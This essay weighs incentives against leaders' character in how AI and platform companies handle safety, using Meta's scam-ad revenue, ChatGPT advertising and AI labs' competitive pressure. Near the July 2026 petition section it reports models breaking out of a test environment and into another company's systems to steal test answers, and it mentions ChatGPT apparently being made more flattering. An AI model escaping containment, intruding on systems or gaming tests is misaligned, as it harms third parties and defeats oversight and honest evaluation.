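# Do incentives or leaders' character better explain how AI and platform companies handle safety and harm?

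## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Companies that run social media platforms or build artificial intelligence decide which posts and advertisements to take down, whether to hold a product back for more testing, and how much to spend on safety staff. Each of these is a *safety or harm decision*, a company's choice about a risk that its product poses to users or to other people. Observers tend to explain such decisions either by incentives, above all how the company earns its money and the rivals it has to keep up with, or by the character of its leaders. Those who point to incentives favour new laws and new sources of revenue, while those who point to character favour new leaders or stronger boards.

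Both explanations fit a decision that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made in late 2024. China blocks Meta's platforms at home but lets Chinese businesses advertise on them to people abroad. Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from these advertisers came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and in the second half of 2024 a special team cut the share to 9%. The team was then asked to pause its work, and Meta disbanded it. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Two Reuters reporters reconstructed these events from internal documents, in articles reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

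Someone who favours incentives would argue that any chief executive would have faced the same financial pressure. Chinese advertisers brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, over a tenth of its revenue, and after the pause Meta let new Chinese advertising agencies back in to "unlock" revenue. Someone who favours character would point to one of the documents, which attributes the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. On this reading, Zuckerberg weighed revenue against fraud victims, and a person with more concern for strangers might have decided differently.

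Meta rejects both versions. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. In a post quoted in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Stone wrote that the pivot was an instruction to "redouble efforts" against fraud everywhere instead of in particular markets. Reuters could not establish how Zuckerberg was involved. But even a full transcript of his instructions would not settle the dispute, because it would not show what somebody else in his position would have done.

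### The basic terms

An *incentive* is a reward or penalty that a choice would bring no matter who held the post. The Chinese advertising revenue and the fine that Meta now risks in Europe are both incentives, because a new chief executive would inherit them. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, gives the maximum penalty for a confirmed breach as 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue.

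A company's *business model* is how it earns its money, for example from advertisers, subscribers or business customers. It creates incentives, as do competitors, investors and the law. An advertising company usually earns more when *engagement* rises. Engagement is how much people use the product, measured by time spent, clicks, messages or daily users. A subscription company needs customers to renew, which may or may not require heavy use.

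Much of the harm these companies cause is an *external cost*, which means that someone else bears it. If a pensioner loses her savings to a fraudulent advertisement, the loss doesn't appear in the platform's accounts unless a court or regulator makes the platform pay. Meta's expenses for the third quarter of 2026, for example, included a charge of $9.89 billion for a settlement with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

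*Character* means a leader's lasting traits, values and beliefs, such as honesty, appetite for risk and concern for others. Beliefs belong on the list because two equally decent people may act very differently if one of them thinks a technology could kill millions and the other thinks that fanciful. The word "lasting" matters too. If the only evidence that a leader is callous is the decision that his callousness should explain, the explanation goes in a circle. (Incentive explanations have their own version of this fault, since after the event one can nearly always find some reward that the decision served.)

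*Discretion* is the range of choices a leader can make before somebody stops or removes the leader. Character can shape a decision only within that range, so it matters who can overrule the leader.

### How five companies earn money and who controls them

Meta reported that advertising brought in $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion revenue in 2025, or 98% (Meta, 2026). The share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's figures.

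Zuckerberg controls Meta through *dual-class shares*, which carry the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes. Class A shares, which the public buys, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), there were about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, and Zuckerberg held nearly all of the Class B. His shares therefore carried about 3.4 billion of the 5.6 billion votes, or 60.8%, although he owned only 13% of the company (Gioino, 2026). The directors could in principle dismiss him as chief executive, but shareholders elect the directors every year, and he has enough votes to decide who they are.

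Other shareholders have tried to change this. A proposal on the dual-class structure won 26.5% of the votes at the 2026 annual meeting, according to *Meta AGM Results*. It failed, but if Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, more than two thirds of the other votes cast were in favour. In October 2026 Zuckerberg's holding companies, which had 56.1% of the votes, approved a new class of non-voting shares by written consent. Meta told the remaining shareholders in its *Information Statement* (2026) that it did not need their approval.

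Zuckerberg's discretion is wide but limited. Before that approval, a committee of directors had rejected his opening request, for 20 new shares per existing share plus a pay package, as "excessive". *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) takes this account from the complaint of shareholders who are suing to stop the plan. They also say that he bullied the committee.

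Google also earns most of its money from advertising, though it has a large business renting out computing power. Its parent company, Alphabet, also has ten-vote shares. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up daily management in 2019 but together kept a narrow majority of the votes, so they can replace the hired chief executive who runs Google. X, formerly Twitter, relies on advertising, with some income from subscriptions and selling data access. Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and later merged it into his other companies, and no other owner can outvote him.

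OpenAI and Anthropic are *frontier AI companies*, which build the most capable general AI models. Google is one too, alongside its older business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earns most of its revenue from subscribers and from businesses that pay to use its models. In 2026 it also began showing advertisements to some users. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sells mainly to businesses and software developers but also has individual subscribers.

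Both are *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Their directors must balance that benefit, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, against the shareholders' financial interest. The legal form lets directors forgo some profit, but outsiders have little power to make them do so, since only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

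Other rules therefore determine who can remove the leader. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. How such boards and trusts behave under pressure is a separate question. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

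### Three questions that people run together

"Was it the incentives or the leader?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that answers the question in one sense may be useless in the others.

The *level question* is why companies of a certain kind generally act as they do. An example is why platforms funded by advertising carry as much fraudulent advertising as they do. The answer has to be something these companies share, and it can be tested by comparing them with companies that lack it, or with themselves before they acquired it.

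The *difference question* asks why one company acts differently from another. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found TikTok "stricter" than Meta with Chinese advertisers and reported that Google required thorough identity checks. All three companies sell advertising, so that shared incentive cannot explain why Meta was laxer. Zuckerberg's character might explain it, but so might other differences among the companies, such as how much each earned from Chinese advertisers or how much trouble each expected from regulators.

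The *what-if question* is what would have happened at this company under another leader or another business model. For example, would a different chief executive, looking at the same $18 billion, have kept the team at work? Nobody can observe the answer. The nearest substitutes are cases in which a company's leader changed but its revenue didn't, or the reverse. Records of what the decision-makers considered and rejected also help.

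When people argue, they switch from one question to another without noticing. "Any company funded by advertising would have done it" is a what-if claim, but its defenders usually support it with facts about how advertising companies generally behave. "Google managed better, so the fault is Zuckerberg's" is also a what-if claim, and it rests on one difference between two companies that differ in many other ways.

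### An invented example

Suppose there are two kinds of company and two kinds of leader, and we can measure what share of its budget each company spends on safety.

| | Cautious leader | Bold leader |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising company | 6% | 4% |
| Subscription company | 11% | 9% |

The cautious leader spends 2 percentage points more than the bold one in either row, and the subscription company spends 5 points more than the advertising company in either column. The what-if question therefore has clear answers here. The company that spends 4% would spend 6% under a cautious leader, or 9% if it kept its bold leader and moved to subscriptions.

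Now suppose a researcher studies only advertising companies. Some spend 6% on safety and others 4%, and the leader accounts for all of the variation. This correctly answers the difference question for advertising companies, but it doesn't show that advertising has no influence on safety spending. Every company in her sample spends 5 points less than it would if it sold subscriptions. An incentive that all the companies share can affect spending at all of them without causing any differences among them. Similarly, a researcher who looked only at companies with bold leaders would find spending of 4% and 9%, and could wrongly conclude that only the business model matters.

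This matters for reading the research on chief executives, which often reports a *CEO effect*, the share of the differences between companies' results that researchers attribute statistically to who the chief executive is. Researchers usually measure these differences by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the four companies in the table, the mean is 7.5% and the variance is 7.25, of which 6.25 comes from the business model and 1 from the leader, so the leader's share is about 14%. If nine companies in ten made their money from advertising, and cautious and bold leaders were equally common in both groups, the leader's share would be 31%. Among advertising companies alone, it would be 100%. A change of leader moves spending by the same 2 percentage points in all three samples, but the CEO effect differs because it depends on which companies are included.

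Real companies are harder to analyze because leaders and business models are not paired at random. If cautious people tend to start subscription companies and bold people tend to start advertising companies, the researcher will see only 11% and 4%. She cannot tell from those two figures that 5 points of the 7-point gap come from the business model and 2 from the leader. A comparison of Meta with Anthropic has this problem, since the two differ in their revenue, rules of control and founders all at once. The leader may also have chosen the business model, in which case part of the apparent effect of incentives is due to the leader.

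So far the two influences have simply added up. They need not. Take a second set of invented figures:

| | Cautious leader | Bold leader |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising company | 5% | 4% |
| Subscription company | 13% | 6% |

Here a cautious leader adds 1 point at the advertising company and 7 at the subscription company. Perhaps the advertising company's investors punish any loss of revenue immediately, which leaves its leader little discretion, while the subscription company has money to spare, so its leader can follow her convictions.

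The 9-point gap between the lowest and highest figures cannot be divided into fixed shares for the leader and the business model, because the effect of each depends on the other. If we start from the bold leader's advertising company and change the leader first, the leader contributes 1 point and the business model then contributes 8. If we change the business model first, it contributes 2 points and the leader 7. Neither order is more correct. It still makes sense to ask in which circumstances the leader matters a lot, and by how much.

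### Explaining a decision and excusing it

A *structural explanation* accounts for a decision by the position a company or leader is in, regardless of who holds that position. Incentives make a choice more likely, but a person still makes it, so the explanation is not an excuse, though critics often hear it as one and companies' defenders sometimes offer it as one ("we have to compete"). If nine in ten chief executives would have paused Meta's team, the position explains the pause rather well, but each of the nine would still have chosen to pause it, knowing what the team was for.

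How far a leader's position excuses a decision depends largely on how free the leader was to decide otherwise. A hired manager whose board would dismiss her for giving up revenue can argue that if she had refused, she would have lost her job and changed nothing, because her successor would have complied. That is a partial defence at best, since she could have resigned or spoken out. Zuckerberg cannot make this argument, because he has enough votes to block his own dismissal. He can still argue that rivals would have gained from his restraint, though whether they would have is a question of fact. He also helped build the position he occupies, so he is more answerable for Meta's dependence on advertising than a successor who inherited it would be.

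Explaining a decision by a leader's character does not establish guilt either. If Zuckerberg believed, on reasonable evidence, that a worldwide effort would protect more people than a team devoted to China, as Stone's account implies, then his own judgement explains the decision, but a bad result would make it a mistake rather than wrongdoing.

Who is to blame also does not determine the remedy. A law that makes fraudulent advertisements cost a platform more than they earn could prevent another decision to allow them, even if one man was wholly at fault for the last one. Removing a leader who was at fault may achieve very little if the successor has the same revenue at stake and reasons about it in the same way.

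## The view that advertising revenue drives harm decisions

People who blame a platform's failings on its incentives usually mean advertising. They argue that a company that earns its money from advertisers will tolerate harmful content whenever it keeps people using the product, and that almost any chief executive would end up allowing it.

### From the advertiser's payment to the product decision

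An advertising company's revenue is the number of advertisements it shows multiplied by their average price. According to The Malketeer's *Meta’s US$200 Billion Year Signals AI Ad Strength*, Meta showed 18% more advertisements in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier and charged 6% more for each. To show more advertisements, a platform must attract more people, keep them longer or irritate them by showing more advertisements per hour. In its results for investors, Meta (2026) lists its "reliance on advertising revenue" as a risk, alongside its ability to maintain "engagement levels".

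To judge engineers who adjust the ranking of posts, managers need a measure that responds within days, such as engagement. Annual revenue is too slow to be useful. For example, PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* reports that Meta credited changes made in late 2025 with a 20% lift in time spent on Threads, its text-based app. If promotions depend on such figures, engineers will look for changes that raise them.

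Companies usually test a change on a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. Suppose a team proposes showing fewer posts that provoke quarrels, and the people in the test spend 1% less time on the app. Every manager can see that loss, but the benefit, perhaps fewer people harassed, may not be measured. The company rejects the proposal, even though nobody involved wanted anyone to be harassed.

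Such a test can also miss money that the change would have brought in, even though it shows the lost hours in the first week. If a calmer product improves the platform's reputation, the newcomers it attracts will be split at random between the test group and the comparison group, so the test won't detect the gain. It also won't detect advertisers who would pay more for the whole platform.

Finally, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so a user's lost sleep doesn't reduce what the company earns from the extra hour of use. Lawsuits can make companies pay for the harm, but they are slow. Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health came years after the design decisions the states complained about.

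The result can be bad even if every employee in this sequence is decent, which is why people who hold this view expect little from a change of leader. But somebody has to choose the measure of success. A chief executive could block any change that increases reports of harassment, however much it increases the time people spend on the platform, and those who hold the advertising view have to explain why so few would.

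### What removing harmful content does to revenue

The way a company charges can change its decision about harmful content. Suppose a platform has 100 users who each spend 10 hours on it, and each hour brings in 10 cents of advertising revenue. Removing some harmful but engaging content would reduce hours per user by 5%, but the more pleasant product would attract 2% more users.

| | Users | Hours each | Revenue from advertising | Revenue from a $1 subscription |
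|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the content | 100 | 10 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Remove it | 102 | 9.5 | $96.90 | $102.00 |

The advertising company loses $3.10 by removing the content and the subscription company gains $2. Neither leader's character has entered the calculation.

To generalize, let g be the growth in users, h the fraction of hours lost per user and a the rise in the price of advertising per hour. Removal multiplies the number of users by (1 + g), the hours by (1 − h) and the price by (1 + a), so advertising revenue rises only if

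(1 + g)(1 − h)(1 + a) > 1.

If g is 2% and h is 5%, the first two terms multiply to 0.969, so removal raises revenue only if the price rises by more than 1/0.969 − 1, or about 3.2%. If advertisers would pay 4% more for the cleaner platform, revenue would be $100.78 and the company would remove the content. If the price didn't change, user growth would have to exceed 5.3% for removal to raise revenue.

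For the subscription company with a fixed fee, the condition is g > 0. That is easier to meet, but it still doesn't depend on harm. If users liked the harmful content and 1% of them would leave if it were removed, both companies would keep it. Removing it would cost the subscription company $1 and the advertising company $5.95.

Suppose the content costs other people $10. Removing it would cost the advertising company $3.10, so the company keeps it unless somebody makes it pay. A one-in-ten chance of a fine would change the decision if the fine were more than $31.

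### A formal model with a less tidy result

The calculation assumes a fixed subscription fee and takes users' response as given. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) dropped both assumptions in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*. In their model, users are spread evenly along a scale of extremeness from 0 to 1, and each posts content at their own level. People dislike reading posts more extreme than their own but don't mind milder ones. A user at level x gains αx from posting, where α measures how much posting matters. The user also gains v from reading, minus the discomfort caused by every more extreme post on the platform.

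The platform chooses a cut-off for how extreme posts can be and removes everything above it. It loses the users who posted that content but gains milder ones. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform wants to maximize its fee multiplied by its number of subscribers.

The advertising platform moderates in more circumstances than the subscription platform, but less heavily when both moderate. It removes content if α is below √(2v), meaning that people care enough about reading compared with posting, and its cut-off is then also √(2v). The subscription platform removes content only at lower values of α, but its cut-off is √(2v/3), which is 42% lower and therefore stricter.

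Putting v = 0.24 into these formulas makes the pattern easier to see. The last row gives the cut-off that maximizes the total benefit to users.

| | Posting matters little (α = 0.2) | Posting matters more (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | Removes content above 0.69 | Removes content above 0.69 |
| Subscription platform | Removes content above 0.40 | Removes nothing |
| Best for users in total | Removes content above 0.60 | Removes nothing |

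In the left-hand column, the advertising platform is too lax for its users' good and the subscription platform is too strict. In the right-hand column, the subscription platform charges a fee of about 0.35, which only the most extreme 29% of potential users will pay. Since these people are hard to offend, removing content would win few new subscribers. This case counts against the expectation that subscriptions will clean up social media in general.

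The last row doesn't measure harm, though, because it includes the pleasure that extreme users take in posting and leaves out everyone who isn't on the platform.

The model also leaves out the pursuit of users' hours, the mechanism that critics of advertising stress most. It assumes that advertising revenue depends on the number of users and not on the hours they spend, which amounts to setting h at zero. On that assumption, the advertising company in the earlier calculation would gain $2 by removing the content, as the subscription company would. Liu and colleagues therefore did not test whether pursuing hours leads companies to keep harmful content. They found that the source of revenue matters even without that pursuit, and that its effect can go in either direction.

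One of the model's results does count clearly against advertising. Executives often blame imperfect filters for the content their platforms fail to remove. In the model, a subscription platform always prefers a perfect filter, but an advertising platform may prefer an imperfect one even if the perfect one is free, because the extreme users it keeps through the filter's errors outnumber the moderate users it loses. This happens when users don't much mind having a post removed.

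The same researchers compared the written policies of 103 social media platforms. The only two that did no moderation were funded mainly by subscriptions, and the platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules. This matches the model, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary, and written rules don't always reflect what platforms do. For example, Meta's rules already prohibited the scams that its Chinese advertisers were running.

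### Hitzig's argument about ChatGPT

Critics of advertising can make a prediction about OpenAI, because it adopted advertising only recently. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on February 9, 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

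Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its stated principles, which said that they would be clearly labelled, appear below the answers and not influence them. She worried that later versions might not, because the company was building an "economic engine" that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Once a company earns advertising revenue, it can see how much money each rule limiting that revenue costs it. Hitzig does not think advertising is immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

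Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years, the company promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig attributes this gradual retreat to an advertising model that rewarded engagement above all else. She thinks more is at stake with ChatGPT because people have told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, thinking it had no hidden motive.

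Facebook's history fits her argument and the rival explanation equally well. Zuckerberg ran the company throughout, so a careless leader could have produced the same sequence of broken promises. OpenAI is a better test, because it has a different leader and published its rules in advance.

In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped blocking advertisements by default where users ask for medical, legal or financial advice, and in August it began to accept advertisements for legal services in the United States, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). Search Engine Journal noted in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) that the original promise was still in OpenAI's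 launch announcement that month. By the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

So OpenAI did loosen one rule within about three months, in the direction Hitzig predicted. It has kept others, still excluding political advertising and conversations about a user's own serious illness, grief or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The software that selects advertisements runs separately from the system that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

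SE Ranking, a company that sells advertising data, found advertisements on 28.69% of the commercial prompts it classed as healthcare. As Search Engine Journal points out, these were shopping queries, not personal health conversations, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its placement rules.

OpenAI can also reply that it said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards matured, and that it now judges conversations more precisely. Either better filters or pressure to sell more advertisements would explain why it relaxed this rule. Stronger evidence for Hitzig's argument would be a change that brought in money despite opposition from OpenAI's own safety staff, or any sign that advertisers were influencing the answers.

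### Doctorow's argument about lost constraints

Advertising revenue alone cannot explain why a company that has always sold advertisements would start to treat people worse. The writer Cory Doctorow offers an explanation in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024). He coined the word "enshittification" for a pattern in which a platform is first good to its users, then exploits them to benefit its business customers, and finally exploits the business customers too. His examples include Uber and Amazon as well as platforms funded by advertising.

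Doctorow observes that the same people are running the same companies and behaving very differently. He doubts that they all had a change of heart, and argues instead that they have lost four constraints:

- *Competition.* Mergers left users with few rivals to move to.
- *Regulation.* A handful of large companies can agree on what to lobby for, and have the profits to pay for it.
- *Self-help.* Users could once protect themselves with tools such as ad blockers, but companies now use intellectual property law against the people who make such tools.
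- *Labour.* Engineers who were hard to replace could refuse to make a product worse. After mass layoffs, their employers can let them go.

On this account, executives always pushed as far as they could, and what they thought was their own virtue was largely fear of the consequences. One such consequence is losing users to a rival. In the earlier calculation, if dissatisfied users could easily switch, removing the harmful content might bring in 6% more users instead of 2%. Advertising revenue would then be $100.70, and a purely selfish company would remove the content.

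The argument has force because a trait that stays the same cannot explain a change in behaviour. But it fits Meta, which Zuckerberg has led throughout, better than Google and Twitter, which have both changed leaders. Doctorow also dates the decline of competition policy to two generations ago, which does not easily explain a sudden deterioration. Of the four constraints he describes, only tech workers' power has clearly weakened recently.

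A more basic difficulty is that leaders gain discretion when constraints disappear, which gives their character more room to affect decisions. Doctorow avoids this conclusion by assuming that all tech bosses would use their new freedom in much the same way. If some would stop earlier than others, then who is in charge matters more once the constraints are gone.

### Objections and replies

Leaders choose how their companies earn money, so blaming the business model instead of them can seem odd. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, then adopted it after internal documents projected a $14 billion loss. OpenAI had hired Fidji Simo to run its consumer products, and Digiday reports that she had led the launch of advertising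 in Facebook's news feed. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot would carry no advertisements.

Defenders of the advertising view can answer that Altman disliked advertising but adopted it when the company needed money, which suggests that his preferences counted for little. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Altman presents advertising as a way to serve people who cannot afford a subscription. Anthropic also gave up less revenue by refusing ads, since it sells mainly to businesses and, as Hitzig notes, has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Still, the objection narrows the advertising view, which may explain how a company behaves once it depends on advertisers but not why it came to depend on them. Mark Zuckerberg, who made that choice at Meta, still runs the company.

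Another objection is that advertisers themselves punish harmful content, because brands don't want their ads next to material such as a beheading video. The formula represents this effect as *a*, the rise in advertising prices, and a rise of only 3.2% was enough to reverse the decision. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Madio and Quinn in which platforms moderate content solely to attract advertisers.

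Advertisers do put pressure on companies, but a company can often satisfy them without protecting users. OpenAI's *Ad policies* bar advertisements from conversations that involve terrorism, fraud or self-harm. This keeps brands away from those conversations, but other rules determine whether the conversations are safe. Where a platform can cheaply keep ads away from harmful content, removing that content barely raises the price of advertising. Advertisers also offer no protection when they are the source of the harm, as with Chinese scam advertisers on Meta. They restrain companies most when the content is conspicuous and their brands cannot avoid it.

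The strongest objection is that subscription companies also pursue engagement, because people cancel services they have stopped using. Hitzig herself cites reports that OpenAI was already optimizing for daily active users before it sold advertisements, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI's statement that it does not optimize for "time spent" is compatible with those reports, because someone who opens the app for two minutes every day counts as a daily active user but adds little to time spent.

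Advertising changes how much a company earns from an extra hour of use. Each chatbot answer costs money to compute, so a flat-fee subscriber who talks to the chatbot all day may be less profitable than one who seldom uses it but keeps renewing. With a free user, a longer conversation gives the company more chances to show advertisements. Anthropic similarly argues that advertising would reward it for the time people spend with Claude, even though the most useful conversation may be short. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its motives.

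When a company has both advertising and subscription revenue, each can restrain the other. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI service deciding whether to include an advertisement in each answer. The most profitable rule is to include one only if the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without it, and that value rises as subscriptions become more profitable. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a chatbot company with a monopoly and finds that a cap on advertising doesn't always help users, because it also reduces the revenue that makes good answers profitable. The effect on users depends on how the company then adjusts its quality and prices. OpenAI already offers a similar trade-off by letting users of its free service turn advertisements off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

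Even so, if the reports about daily users are right, OpenAI was pursuing engagement before it had any advertising revenue to protect. Subscriptions explain part of that, but most ChatGPT users pay nothing. A company that is losing money and has to keep raising more has another reason to want those users back every day, because investors look at how fast its audience is growing.

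## The view that competition and investors drive AI safety decisions

Anthropic sells no advertising, and OpenAI sold none until 2026, yet both keep releasing more powerful models while their leaders warn that the technology could escape human control. Many observers attribute this to competition. Frontier models cost so much to build that the companies need investors and rapid growth, and customers can leave for a rival with a better model. On this view, a leader who held a model back for six months of extra testing would lose customers, then investors, and eventually the means to build frontier models.

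### The cost of staying at the frontier

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Investors have to cover the difference. In June 2026 the company, valued at $852 billion, announced that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Parekh expects the sale in 2027 (2026, *AI*).

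Anthropic, by contrast, already makes money on its operations, but it has promised to spend far more than it earns. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its share offering lists $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and Anthropic must pay about 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total commitments nearer $800 billion and gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that quarterly rate, the payments Anthropic cannot cancel equal more than six years of revenue.

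Fixed payments make delaying a model more expensive. Suppose a company expects $80 billion in revenue next year, and its only cost is a fixed $60 billion for computing. If holding back a model reduces revenue by 10%, profit falls from $20 billion to $12 billion, a drop of 40%. If the company could also cut its computing bill by 10%, profit would fall only to $18 billion.

Investors add to the pressure because they are paying for growth. Tully reports that Anthropic is expected to be valued at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, at least 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both companies are under pressure to keep improving their models to justify such valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. The companies must earn that money back while keeping customers from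 moving to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply.

Customers seem to respond to rivals' releases. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of Astra, OpenAI's rival model. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it automates AI research. Many safety researchers want to slow this development more than any other, because AI systems that design their successors might improve faster than people can check them.

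Still, these pressures constrain some companies more than others. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits, so they depend less on outside capital. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, so a few months' delay would not bankrupt it. The figures show that slowing down would be costly, but not that it would put every company out of business.

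### The July 2026 petition

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace AI development. Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

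The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports the number of signatories on the first day. Of those, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a saved copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

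The petition came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less cautious rivals. They said the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing down at once.

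Supporters of the incentive explanation treat this as strong evidence. The signatories work for companies with different leaders, business models and governance, yet they describe the same constraint. Most are not chief executives with decisions to defend, and 267 of those who signed on the first day did so anonymously, so they gained no public credit. Some added comments, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever is willing to "move fastest and accept the most risk".

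The signatories are not a representative sample, though. Nearly half came from Anthropic, which attracts people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division. People who thought their company could safely slow down on its own had less reason to sign.

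The petition is also better evidence of what people inside the companies believe than of what would happen if one company slowed down. Their belief may be enough to explain their decisions, since a leader who expects slowing down to ruin the company will keep going even if that expectation is wrong. But if it is wrong, the leader's beliefs, which are part of character, partly explain the decision, and another leader with a more accurate view of the market might have waited.

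### Who gains from having no choice

A chief executive who says that competition forces his company to keep developing AI may be right, but he also benefits from saying it. He presents continued development as a necessity instead of a decision, and makes someone else responsible for stopping it. Endorsing a future slowdown that binds everyone requires no sacrifice from a company today and can improve its reputation with staff, customers and governments.

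OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models, but Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits he proposed depended on coordination across the industry. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's prospectus, which he reads as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the other companies do.

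A self-interested statement can still be true, and it is more believable if the leader has tried the alternatives still open to him. In September 2026 the sponsors of three state AI laws, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing among themselves. Such an agreement would not require any company to slow down alone, but it might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. One OpenAI signatory named this as an obstacle. A leader who had sought legal permission for such an agreement, or offered to slow down if named rivals did, could more credibly say he had no choice than one who had only signed a petition.

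### A two-company game

Axios calls the companies' situation a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two companies each choose to go slow or fast. In each cell below, the first number is our company's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| We go slow | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
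| We go fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival goes slow, we get 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If the rival goes fast, we get 2 by going fast and 1 by going slow. Going fast is better for us whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so we both go fast and get 2 each, although we would each have got 3 if both had gone slow.

Suppose the leader also cares about the rival's payoff and counts each point of it as w points of her own. If the rival goes slow, going slow is worth 3 + 3w to her and going fast is worth 4 + w, so she goes slow only if w is more than 0.5. If the rival goes fast, going slow is worth 1 + 4w and going fast is worth 2 + 2w, which gives the same condition. Concern for others can therefore change her decision, but only if she values a competitor's gain at more than half her own, and few chief executives do.

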